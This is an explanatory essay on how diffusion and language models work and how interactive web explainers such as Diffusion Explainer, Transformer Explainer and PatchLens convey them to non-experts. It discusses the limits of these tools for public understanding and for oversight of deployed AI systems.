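# Interactive visual explanation of diffusion models and the public understanding of frontier AI

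## Diffusion models, interactive explainers and the question of transfer

A diffusion model generates an image or other data by starting from random noise and removing predicted noise in many steps. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model released in August 2022, generates a picture from a user's text description, called the prompt. Researchers and engineers from the academic group CompVis, the company Stability AI and the non-profit LAION made the model, and anyone may download it.

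An interactive explainer is a visual explanation that lets users change inputs or settings and see how the model responds. Diffusion Explainer, a free web page from Georgia Tech and IBM Research, does this for Stable Diffusion. The paper on it, *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), reports more than 10,300 users from 124 countries. Its makers built the page for non-experts (people without training in machine learning) because artists, policymakers and others now have to argue about such models and mostly cannot follow the technical articles.

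It is much less clear that interactive visual explanation carries over to the systems people use today. Many of those systems write text, and the ones that make pictures have filters and hidden instructions that a diagram of a neural network does not show. Judging whether it carries over requires some knowledge of what there is to explain.

### Learning to remove noise

The idea of a diffusion model dates from 2015. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that one could produce high-quality pictures. Their training procedure begins with finished photographs and spoils them on purpose. To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, and the procedure mixes each of them with random noise:

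x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here x_0 is the original image and x_t is the same image after t steps of noising. The noise, e, is a fresh random draw from a bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) for every number in the image. The share of signal left at step t, a_t, falls from almost 1, where the image is nearly clean, to almost 0, where only noise remains. The formula uses square roots because a_t is a share of the variance, which scales with the square of the values. This keeps the overall spread of the values roughly constant as noise replaces the image.

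If a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise draw is −1 and a_t is 0.64, the noised pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the noise is known, the calculation can be reversed: (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. Finding the noise is therefore equivalent to finding the image, so the neural network in a diffusion model only has to predict the noise, e, from x_t and t. During training, the software repeatedly picks an image, a step and some noise, computes x_t, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. Ho and colleagues also tried having the network predict the clean image directly, but this produced worse images in early experiments.

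"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" used 1,000 steps and set the amount of noise per step so that a_t ends at about 0.00004. The original image then has a weight of roughly 0.006 in the mix, so it is practically gone.

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise with no photograph underneath. The network predicts which part of the input is noise, the sampler removes a little of it, and the process repeats. Removing all the predicted noise at once would leave a blur, because a network that minimises squared error gives the average of all the pictures that might lie under the noise. After each small step, fewer pictures are compatible with what remains, so the next prediction is more definite and an image gradually takes shape.

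### From prompt to picture in Stable Diffusion

Adding and removing noise on every pixel is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that a leading pixel-based model needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to produce 50,000 images. The paper's solution, which Stable Diffusion uses, is to compress the image first with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent.

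Stable Diffusion compresses a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) into a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 (16,384 numbers), a forty-eighth as many. Rombach and colleagues reasoned that most of the data in a digital image describes detail nobody notices, so a compressor could handle that detail with little computation and leave the diffusion model to work on what the picture shows. They tested this by training models at several levels of compression with the same computing budget. Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of 8 gave far better pictures than working on raw pixels, while a factor of 32 threw away too much information and quality stalled.

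Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), a guide for programmers, follows a single request through the system. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder turns them into a table of 77 rows with 768 numbers in each. The number of rows is fixed, so the software pads short prompts and cuts off the end of long ones. The encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model trained on images with their captions. That training pushed the numbers for a caption close to those for its own image and away from those for other images, so the numbers CLIP produces for a phrase already carry information about how things look. Stable Diffusion's developers used this encoder without changing it.

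Next the program generates a random latent from a number called the seed. The same prompt, settings and seed therefore give the same picture every time, and changing the seed gives a different one.

In the refinement stage, the noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to capture the overall layout and then enlarges it to restore detail. It receives the current latent, the step number and the table of text numbers. The text influences the prediction through cross-attention. For each location in the latent, the network scores how relevant each token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the text information in those proportions. In a prompt about an astronaut on a horse, the token for "horse" can have a large weight in one region and almost none in another. A separate rule, the scheduler, uses the predicted noise to calculate the next latent.

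This process usually takes about fifty rounds. Hugging Face reran one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse, with the same seed but only 15 rounds. The composition stayed the same, but the spacesuit and the horse had visible faults. After the last round, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

### The guidance scale

A model built like this tends to follow its prompt only loosely. The standard cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to replace an older method that needed a second network to recognise images. At every step the noise predictor runs twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

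ê = e_u + w (e_c − e_u)

In this formula, e_c is the noise prediction with the prompt (c for conditional) and e_u is the prediction without it (u for unconditional). The guidance scale w sets how strongly the prompt steers each step, and ê is the prediction the sampler uses. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) wrote the formula in this form in *GLIDE*, for an OpenAI image generator. The network must also be trained to predict noise without a prompt, so developers blank out some of the captions during training (20 percent for GLIDE, 10 percent for the later releases of Stable Diffusion's first version).

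Diffusion Explainer offers four settings of the scale. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a difference of 0.3.

| Scale w | Calculation | Result ê | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 + 0 × 0.3 | 0.2 | The prompt has no influence, and the picture may show anything |
| 1 | 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 | 0.5 | The prompt counts but nothing amplifies it; the result is often hard to make out |
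| 7 | 0.2 + 7 × 0.3 | 2.3 | A realistic picture that fits the prompt closely |
| 20 | 0.2 + 20 × 0.3 | 6.2 | An exaggerated picture |

The entry for scale 0 follows directly from the formula, and *Generative Models* (2026) also states that at zero the model disregards the guidance signal and behaves as if it had no prompt. The descriptions for 1, 7 and 20 come from *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same tool. That paper correctly describes the final noise as a weighted sum of a generic and a prompt-specific part. Above a scale of 1, the sum falls outside the range between the two parts. At 7, for example, the prediction with the prompt has a weight of 7 and the one without it a weight of −6, so the sampler moves past the first and away from the second. Most people will misread the description because they will imagine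 a blend, as of two paints, which always stays between its ingredients.

The size of the results suggests why a scale of 20 is too high. The training noise came from a bell curve that produces values beyond 6.2 in either direction less than once in a billion draws, yet the sampler now has to use such a value as its estimate. (I chose the gap of 0.3 for easy arithmetic, but the multiplication works the same way in real cases.) Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that high scales in Google's Imagen model pushed the predicted pixel values outside the range of the training images. Because each step starts from the output of the one before, the errors built up into garish, unnatural colours and sometimes left no usable picture. This account fits Stable Diffusion only loosely, because Imagen's base model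 works on pixels, while Stable Diffusion works on latents, which have no such fixed range.

Stronger guidance also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrated this with a toy problem of three overlapping clouds of points, one for each category. As they increased guidance, each cloud moved away from the others and shrank into a small region. The outputs in each category become more typical of it and more like one another.

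No setting is right for every purpose. On a standard benchmark, Rombach and colleagues found that a scale of 1.5 nearly halved the statistical distance between their model's pictures and real photographs, from 23.31 to 12.63. They used 10 for the sample pictures in the same paper. Hugging Face recommends values between 7 and 8.5 and sets 7.5 by default. The symbol w also causes confusion. In Ho and Salimans's paper it is one less than it is here, so their 0 is the 1 in the table.

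### How a language model writes

Much of the research on what people understand about AI concerns chatbots, whose language models usually produce text one token at a time rather than by diffusion. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand or more, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

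Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The usual conversion raises the constant 2.718 to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities become about 87, 12 and 2 percent, and the text becomes more predictable. Temperature is a little like the guidance scale, in that both control the balance between variety and typicality.

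The model processes the text through many layers to produce the scores. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer revises, partly by using information from earlier tokens through attention, a mechanism similar to the one that brings the prompt into the U-Net. The last token's final list is used to compute the scores for the next token. The model gains these abilities first by training to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, then by training further on examples and ratings of good answers. The loop itself does not look up facts or check whether sentences are true, although a product may add search engine results to the text that the model continues.

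Stable Diffusion revises the whole latent at every step, so a viewer can watch one picture sharpen, whereas a language model only adds tokens and can correct an earlier one only by writing more. Either process can produce images or text. Rombach and colleagues were competing with image generators that built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and *Diffusion Explorer* (Helbling and Chau, 2025) points out that diffusion now underlies some systems that generate text. The lesson that "AI pictures come out of noise" is therefore true of Stable Diffusion but may not hold for the product on a person's phone.

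### Three things to explain

In an interactive explainer, unlike an illustrated article or a video, the display responds to what the user does. Diffusion Explainer replays images that its makers computed beforehand for a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't need to run a model. Diffusion Explorer, which Helbling and Chau describe, uses live inference, meaning that a model runs while the user watches. Its models are tiny and arrange dots on a plane instead of making pictures. A user can draw a shape with the mouse, and within about ten seconds the browser trains a diffusion model to reproduce it. AI4K12's *Diffusion Demo*, which is for schools, has pupils experiment with Stable Diffusion itself to learn what the seed, the guidance scale and the latent do.

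All three tools mainly explain a model's architecture, meaning its parts and the order in which they work. This explanation is the same for every picture the model makes. It covers why a new seed changes the result and why a 200-word prompt is cut short.

Understanding a diffusion model's architecture helps only a little in explaining why one particular picture looks as it does. Changing one word of the prompt while holding the seed fixed will show what that word contributed, and Diffusion Explainer has a view for such comparisons. But an illustrator who recognises her own style in a stranger's picture wants to know which of the billions of training images influenced it, and watching noise turn into an image will not tell her.

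A deployed system combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, retrieval, tools and an interface. Stable Diffusion had a content filter from the start, and Hugging Face warned its readers that they might get a plain black image if the filter judged a result unsuitable. When this happens, the noise predictor and the decoder have worked as usual, and the filter has then discarded the picture. A user who understands denoising could still mistake the black image for a failure of the model. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the document that accompanies the download, describes the model as "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms" because its training data included adult material. A product's behaviour depends on components like these, which the company that runs it can change quickly without changing the model.

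### Understanding a system and checking it

Public legibility is the degree to which people without training can form a correct and usable account of how a system works. Knowing that the seed fixes the starting noise is a small part of such an account. Someone who knows this expects a different picture when she enters the same prompt again, does not conclude that the program has reinterpreted her request, and knows to write down the seed if she wants the first picture back. The account must be usable as well as correct because a person can recite that the model removes noise and still predict nothing from it.

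Oversight-relevant transparency is information or access that lets a regulator, auditor, court or outside researcher check a claim about a system and act on the result. Suppose a photographer claims that Stable Diffusion has memorised one of her pictures. In the model card, CompVis named the training dataset, said it had not removed duplicates, reported some memorisation of duplicated images, and linked to a page for searching the dataset. As long as such a search works, a court's expert can check whether and how often the photograph appears in the dataset, then prompt the model and compare its outputs with the photograph. A match in the dataset would let both sides test the claim, though it would not prove that a given output copied the photograph.

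Lee and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two, perhaps unintentionally. To demonstrate their tool, they invented a policymaker, Troy, who wants artists to be compensated when image generators exploit their work. He has heard of software that claims to trace a generated picture back to its human sources. Troy tries different seeds and guidance scales, opens the diagram of the text encoder, and gains a sound understanding of how Stable Diffusion works. He also concludes that analysing the image without the prompt will not reveal an artist's contribution, and that attribution needs more research. The story is fiction and not evidence that real policymakers learn this much, but its ending is realistic. Troy can judge the tracing software better because he understands the process, but he still has no way to settle an artist's claim.

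Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers adjusted during training. They are very useful to researchers who want to test the model, but they don't help someone understand why it drew a hand with six fingers.

The first question is whether interactive explanation, which developed around small or openly available models, gives non-experts a correct and usable account of the generative systems they use now. The second is how much of what regulators, auditors and courts need can come from public understanding when they make decisions about such systems, and what must come from access and records that no explainer contains.

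## How the explainers are built and what they leave out

Diffusion Explainer opens on a diagram of Stable Diffusion, with a prompt at one end and a finished picture at the other. Two boxes between them represent the text processing and the loop that removes noise from the latent. An animation shows the loop, and a timestep control lets the user stop at any of the 50 steps to see the picture at that point.

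Users click to see the details. The text box expands to show the prompt splitting into tokens and the tokens turning into numbers, and clicking the encoder opens a panel about CLIP and how it links words and images. The other box expands to show noise prediction and noise removal. From there, users can open a guidance panel that shows the predictions with and without the prompt and has a slider with four settings for the guidance scale. Lee and colleagues chose this arrangement to show beginners how the overall structure connects to the individual operations, because existing articles covered only one or the other.

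The page has to convert each latent into a picture before people can view it. It shows each step as a thumbnail, computed from the latent with a simple linear formula, and again at full size. Stable Diffusion normally decodes only once, after the last step, so in ordinary use it doesn't produce the sequence of increasingly sharp pictures that the page shows.

A second view compares two prompts that differ in a few keywords. In the main example, one prompt asks for a cute and adorable bunny as a "pixar character" and the other leaves Pixar out. The bunny keeps its pose, but with the extra words it looks more like a cartoon and has brighter colours. The view also plots each generation as a trail of dots, using a method called UMAP to place the latents in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The user can watch the two trails diverge.

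The tool takes all of this from stored results. The user picks one of 13 prompts, which follow a template and use keywords popular with prompt writers at the time, such as "trending on artstation". Lee and colleagues also fixed the number of steps and used a single scheduler. The policymaker in their demonstration tries three seeds, which, combined with 13 prompts and four guidance values, give 156 pictures. The tool may hold more seeds, but every picture it shows was made in advance. Visitors can't write their own prompts, so they can't ask for two rabbits or for a rabbit in the style of a painter they know.

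The page uses stored results because people learn little from a slider that takes minutes to respond. WebGPU, which gives web pages access to a computer's graphics processor, could already run Stable Diffusion in a browser, but in 2023 only Chrome supported it and one picture took at least a few minutes. Stored results also let any number of people use the page at once, because the server only has to send files.

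Lee and colleagues had a different reason for leaving out the structure of the U-Net and the training of the model. They judged both too advanced for their audience, and one participant in their user study did find a blog post's account of the U-Net's layers overwhelming. But the U-Net contains cross-attention, the mechanism that brings the prompt to particular regions of the image. Without it, a user learns that the text steers the noise prediction but not how the word "bunny" comes to affect one part of the picture more than another.

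### The designs it inherited

Much of this format is older than diffusion models. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) described TensorFlow Playground, a Google web page where users train a small neural network on dots in a plane. They can add layers, change how fast the network learns or choose among four artificial datasets, and the display responds at once. The page was designed to make changes "rapid, incremental and reversible", so that people would try things without fear of breaking them. Each unit of the network contains a small map of its response to every point on the plane, so users can see straight dividing lines in the first layer combine into curved regions in later layers. The page's web address stores the settings of an experiment, so a teacher can send a class a failing network and ask why it fails.

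*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. One network, the generator, produces fakes while another is trained to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. GAN Lab's networks produce dots instead of images, because a photograph has too many dimensions to plot directly and Kahng and colleagues thought that any method of reducing them to two would distract beginners from the model itself. Users can draw their own target shape and train either network alone. If they update only the generator, its dots first move towards the real ones and then drift to the wrong places, because the other network is out of date.

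Kahng and colleagues warned that even a few people training models at the same time could overwhelm a powerful server. Running the networks in the user's browser also solved this problem, because each visitor's own computer does the computation.

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) introduced real photographs. The tool runs a small image-recognition network that sorts pictures into ten classes, including pizza, koala and school bus, with about 70.8 percent accuracy. An overview shows every layer. Clicking on a unit opens an animation of its calculation, and another click shows the formula with the actual numbers. Diffusion Explainer's expanding boxes follow this pattern.

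CNN Explainer gives users more freedom than Diffusion Explainer by accepting their own photographs, but its network can only sort them into ten categories. There is no category for dogs, so the network classifies a photograph of a dog as some mixture of koala, red panda and the other eight. Wang and colleagues considered showing how the network learns, but decided that this would require a visual design that didn't fit the rest of the tool, a large download of training pictures and a long wait.

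These tools mainly served people who wanted to build neural networks. Smilkov and colleagues based their choice of controls on their experience teaching software engineers, and Wang and colleagues wanted to help students design their own models. A diagram of parts and settings is the natural place for such users to start. Lee and colleagues had artists and policymakers in mind but kept the same kind of diagram. Such a diagram works well for explaining how a model makes a picture, but much less well for explaining whose pictures the model was trained on or who decided what it should refuse.

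### Toy models, small models and recordings

Diffusion Explorer, by Helbling and Chau, does for diffusion what GAN Lab did for adversarial networks. It shows the geometry of diffusion, the paths that points take from random noise to a shape the user has drawn, and has no text encoder or latent to display. A user can pick a starting point and see its jagged route, while contour lines show the whole cloud of points changing smoothly. It also displays new samples after each round of training, so the user can watch a diffusion model improve, which Diffusion Explainer's stored pictures can't show.

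When the dots in the display form a smiling face, each dot stands for one complete output, the equivalent of a whole picture in Stable Diffusion, and the face represents the range of outputs the model can produce. A newcomer could easily take the dots for pixels and conclude that the model has drawn a single face. Helbling and Chau plan to add an explanatory article, which they expect will make the tool much more useful.

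Language models are harder to display because their intermediate results are lists of numbers that don't form a recognizable picture. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws these lists as coloured bands that flow through the diagram from the input text to the next token. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, is a stack of similar blocks that each contain attention. Transformer Explainer shows one block at a time and, within it, one of several attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. The user can page through the others.

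The model is the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has about 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It runs in the browser on any text the user types. A panel shows the last stage of the calculation, from raw scores to probabilities to the chosen token. In one example, lowering the temperature gives "visualize" a 73 percent chance of coming next, while a much higher temperature reduces that to 22 percent and makes the four alternatives almost as likely. Users can also restrict the choice to the k most likely tokens (top-k), or to the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p (top-p). Cho and colleagues wanted to correct the common description of temperature as a "creativity" control, and users who move the temperature slider can see that it only changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

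The developers chose GPT-2 because it is well known, runs quickly and has an architecture similar to that of later models. On the advice of instructors, they simplified the diagram by reducing several components that mainly keep the calculation stable to dots and lines, with short explanations that appear when a user points at them. Because the model takes time to download, the page also includes five example prompts with stored results.

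By contrast, LLM Visualization shows the algorithm "down to every add & multiply", as the software engineer Brendan Bycroft describes it, in a three-dimensional model that the user can fly around. This is possible because the network is tiny. According to Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024), it has only around 85,000 parameters and only sorts six letters alphabetically. Hackaday adds that larger models work on the same principles. That is fair as a description of the arithmetic, but sorting six letters doesn't show what a large model can do with it. Cho and colleagues also object that the tool doesn't accept users' own text and presents the mathematics all at once.

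Model size matters much less when an explainer replays recorded outputs. For *AnimatedLLM*, Kasner and Dušek (2026) ran several open models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, on hand-picked prompts and saved the tokens and probabilities. Their web page replays these records as animations and works on a phone. It is available in five languages with prompts for each, so a teacher can show how the same model splits Czech or Ukrainian into tokens. Users can pause and step through an animation but can't change the prompt to see how the output would change. Teachers who can code can record examples from their own prompts, using programs that Kasner and Dušek provide.

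### Reading and changing a model's internal states

A person who has worked through one of these tools may know what attention is but not why a model answered "Rome". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built PatchLens to try to fill this gap for people without training in the field. It uses two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers read or alter a trained model's internal states to find out how it produces its outputs.

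One technique, the logit lens, uses a step that every language model already performs. After the last layer, the model has a list of numbers called a state. To score each token in its vocabulary, it multiplies the state by that token's list of weights, number by number, and adds up the products. Suppose each list had two numbers instead of thousands. If the state was (2, 1) and the weights were (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "Rome", Paris would score 2 + 1 = 3 and Rome 2 − 1 = 1. The logit lens also applies this step to the states of earlier layers, which the model would normally just pass to the next layer. This ranks the tokens by how closely they match each intermediate state.

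PatchLens shows these readings in a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. In the main example, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Clicking on the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 shows a ranked list with "France" first and "Paris" third. A state can only draw on its own token and those before it, so this state contains information about the tower's location without any input from the words "is in the city of".

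Users can easily read too much into such a list. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first halfway through, and the model may rely on information that never appears near the top. Lincroft and colleagues saw this difficulty in an early workshop, where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a smaller Llama model. One student entered the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. "Steward" ranked high in several intermediate states, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student had found something interesting but didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from it. The lens also couldn't show whether "steward" influenced the answer.

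Activation patching tests for influence by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. PatchLens does this with two prompts and three runs:

1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", predicts "Paris", and the software saves the state for "Tower" at layer 20.
2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the software replaces the state for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved state for "Tower". The remaining layers then run as usual.

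In the third run, the model predicts "Paris" although the prompt still names the Colosseum, so the state for "Tower" is enough to switch the answer in this setting. The user runs the experiment by dragging a cell from one grid to the other, and a third grid shows which later states changed.

The result is causal evidence, which none of the architecture diagrams can provide, but it is narrow. It does not show that the model stores the tower's location only at that point, or that layer 20 would matter for a different pair of landmarks. Researchers repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and prompts before drawing such conclusions. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time, and Lincroft and colleagues turned down a request for more because they wanted to keep the idea clear.

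A failed patch is also hard for a beginner to interpret. If the answer remains "Rome", the relevant information may be elsewhere, or the user may have written an unsuitable pair of prompts. The methods work best when the answer is a single predictable token, so they don't suit most of what people type into a chatbot. A prompt that ends with a full stop mainly produces punctuation, and an answer made of several tokens shows up as a fragment such as "co". These limits make free text entry less useful than it sounds, so PatchLens begins with tested examples and offers hints.

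### Size, live inference and freedom of choice

Lincroft and colleagues argue that building for the browser requires a compromise. A large model can't run live on an ordinary visitor's computer, so a tool has to use a small model, replay stored results, or run the computation elsewhere.

| Tool | Model | Live inference | What the user can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Visualization | nano-gpt, about 85,000 parameters | Yes, in the browser | The viewpoint; the task is fixed |
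| Diffusion Explorer | Tiny diffusion models of dots on a plane | Yes, in the browser, including training | The shape to learn, the training objective and the sampler |
| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2 Small, about 124 million parameters | Yes, in the browser | Any short text, temperature, top-k and top-p |
| Diffusion Explainer | Stable Diffusion | No, stored results | One of 13 prompts, the seed and four guidance values |
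| AnimatedLLM | Several open models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 | No, stored results | A model and a prepared prompt |
| PatchLens | From GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | Yes, on remote servers | Any text, and one internal state to patch |

Users benefit from a choice only if it bears on what they want to learn, so how much each tool in the table lets them do is a poor basis for ranking the tools. Diffusion Explainer's four guidance values are enough to show that too little guidance produces an image that doesn't match the prompt and too much degrades the image. But its 13 prompts are useless to someone who wants to know how Stable Diffusion treats her own profession or name, because they are about other things, however well the page explains them.

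The limit on model size may also have changed since Lee and colleagues measured it. Cho and colleagues wrote in 2026 that large models remained difficult to run in browsers, but they cited the Diffusion Explainer paper, whose figures date from 2023. Still, no likely improvement will let a visitor's laptop run a model of 405 billion parameters, which is more than three thousand times the size of GPT-2 Small.

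Remote serving gets around this. PatchLens sends each prompt to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that runs open models and lets outside programs read and change their internal states. A user with only a browser can experiment on a model far too large for an ordinary computer. PatchLens is the only tool in the table that runs a very large model live on any text the user chooses.

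The main drawback is dependence on somebody else's computers. PatchLens stops working if the research service closes or runs out of capacity, whereas any ordinary web server can deliver AnimatedLLM's pages. Kahng and colleagues' earlier warning about simultaneous users applies again, and every prompt leaves the user's device. *TransforLearn*, Gao, Shao and colleagues' explainer of machine translation, accepts the user's own sentences and also relied on a server. Cho and colleagues say it is not available online.

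Running a model on a server also doesn't add space on the screen. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has 126 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens fills 1,260 cells, and PatchLens has to collapse most of the layers. *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) faces the same limit with an image classifier that runs on a remote server and accepts users' photographs. To keep the model's workings readable, its designers cut each photograph into nine patches instead of the usual 196. With one extra token for the whole image, nine patches give an attention table of 100 numbers, which fits on a page, while 196 would give 38,809. The coarse grid makes the model less accurate, so it may still recognise a dog but get the breed wrong.

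This kind of remote serving requires open weights, or at least an owner who lets outsiders read the model's internal states. ChatGPT and Claude show their users only finished replies, so PatchLens could not include either of them even with a larger server.

### What the diagrams leave out

Several of these tools show how training works but give very little information about what a large model was trained on. In TensorFlow Playground, GAN Lab and Diffusion Explorer, the data are a few hundred dots or so, all visible on screen. One view in AnimatedLLM shows a language model predicting the next token of a text, comparing its prediction with the real one and adjusting its parameters. This explains the procedure well, but a newspaper couldn't use it to find out whether a language model learned from the paper's archive. No diagram could display billions of documents or images, but a page could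 link to a searchable index, as Stable Diffusion's model card does, or at least state where the data came from and what the developers removed.

Most of the tools also leave out fine-tuning, the further training on examples and ratings of good answers. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 Small, which learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a user's question with another question instead of an answer. Much of what people notice about a chatbot, such as its polite tone and its refusals, comes largely from fine-tuning, which GPT-2 Small never had. PatchLens offers some models both with and without chat training, so a user can run the same prompt on both versions and compare. Kasner and Dušek plan to add views of fine-tuning to AnimatedLLM.

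Safety testing would be harder to add to this format. Before releasing a model, a developer may send it thousands of harmful requests and count how often it complies. The result is a rate over many outputs, and it depends on which requests the developer tries and what counts as a failure. An explainer follows one output from beginning to end, so even an accurate display of a refusal would not show whether the model refuses 60 percent of such requests or 99.9 percent.

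The explainers also leave out the product around the model. Diffusion Explainer's diagram ends at the enlarged picture and omits the content filter that could replace it with a black image. The language-model tools mostly start from the text the user typed, although a chatbot's model also receives hidden instructions, earlier messages and sometimes search results. This difference bothered the philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop. Several doubted that the technique applied to their questions, because the model in front of them didn't behave like an assistant.

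PatchLens now opens with slides that warn users about this difference. Lincroft and colleagues think users' return from the explainer to the application deserves as much attention, since people learn about a model and then go back to an application built around one. Part of this could be fairly simple to show. Hidden instructions are text that the model processes like the rest of its input, so a tool with free text entry could let users place instructions before a question and watch the probabilities change. The designers could use a real product's instructions only if the company published them.

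## Technical tests of whether the picture matches the model in use

An interactive explainer can give someone a false belief even if every caption is correct. The display may distort what its model computes, or it may accurately show a model very different from the one in the product they use.

### Distances on a flat map

Diffusion Explainer's comparison view draws the generations for two prompts as trails of dots that start together and drift apart. Each dot stands for a latent of 16,384 numbers, which UMAP projects onto a plane. Some distortion is unavoidable because a plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far apart, while a space of 16,384 dimensions can hold 16,385. If four prompts lead to four equally distant latents, any flat map must put some of them closer together than others.

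UMAP gives up accurate distances to keep neighbours together. According to *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), the relative positions of clusters in such a map are largely arbitrary, so groups that touch on the screen may be far apart in the data. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compared UMAP with a similar method, t-SNE, on repeated resamplings of the same data. Distances between dots varied much more with UMAP, although the two methods had similar average scores for keeping neighbours together. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets and found that the amount of change from run to run differed widely between datasets.

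Lee and colleagues tested their map by varying the neighbourhood size from 5 to 30 and trying a wide range of spacing settings and three random seeds. They saw no significant effect on the local structure, which is some reason to trust which dots are neighbours. The test gives no reason to trust the width of the gap between two trails, though users will naturally look at that gap to judge how much the word "pixar" mattered. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that professional researchers also commonly interpret distances between clusters in maps that do not preserve those distances.

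Research on diffusion itself gives a better idea of what the trails should look like. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the universal structure in deterministic generative diffusion*, traced the path from noise to output in models of images, audio, text and three-dimensional shapes, using samplers that add no fresh noise along the way. In all four models, one straight direction accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation along a path, and the slight bend that remained had nearly the same shape in every run. The group's earlier paper, *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025), compared the shape to a boomerang and found it regardless of the architecture, the conditions on the output or the content. Different prompts lead to different places by similarly shaped paths, so if one trail on the UMAP plot hooks left and another loops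 right, the difference in shape probably comes from the map.

How straight the path looks depends on the coordinates. Chen and colleagues use coordinates in which the image keeps its full strength and noise is added to it. Stable Diffusion reduces the weight on the image as it increases the weight on the noise, so that the squares of the two weights add up to one. Without rescaling, the path would therefore look more like a quarter of a circle, which is still very different from loops and clusters.

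To show distances reliably, a designer could plot the average difference between the two latents at each step. If both prompts used the same seed, the line would start at zero and rise as the prompts made the images diverge. The plot would be duller than the animated trails, but users could read the difference directly from the line's height.

### Previews of unfinished pictures

The thumbnails in Diffusion Explainer are approximate in a less harmful way. Stable Diffusion's decoder is a neural network that turns each location in the latent, together with its surroundings, into a block of 8 × 8 pixels, or 192 colour values. The usual linear shortcut produces one coloured dot per location by taking three weighted sums of the four numbers there. This can show layout and colour but not the fine texture that the decoder adds. Lee and colleagues don't measure the difference, but that hardly matters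 for a user who only wants to see the image emerge.

The choice of what to preview matters more. At every step, the network's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture, by the same arithmetic that recovered the pixel value of 0.5 from a noisy −0.2. Chen and colleagues (2025) treat these estimates as a second path that steers the path of the noisy samples. Diffusion Explainer previews the latent itself, so the early frames look like static even when the estimate already shows a blurred layout. A user could easily conclude that the first steps accomplish nothing. Showing the estimate beside the latent would correct this.

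### Readouts and interventions in language models

The logit lens applies a model's last step to the states of earlier layers, which assumes that those layers encode information in much the same way as the last one. Other versions, such as the tuned lens, learn a correction for each layer. Lincroft and colleagues chose the raw version for PatchLens, despite its lower fidelity, because a corrected lens requires fitting for every model and adds a step that the model never performs.

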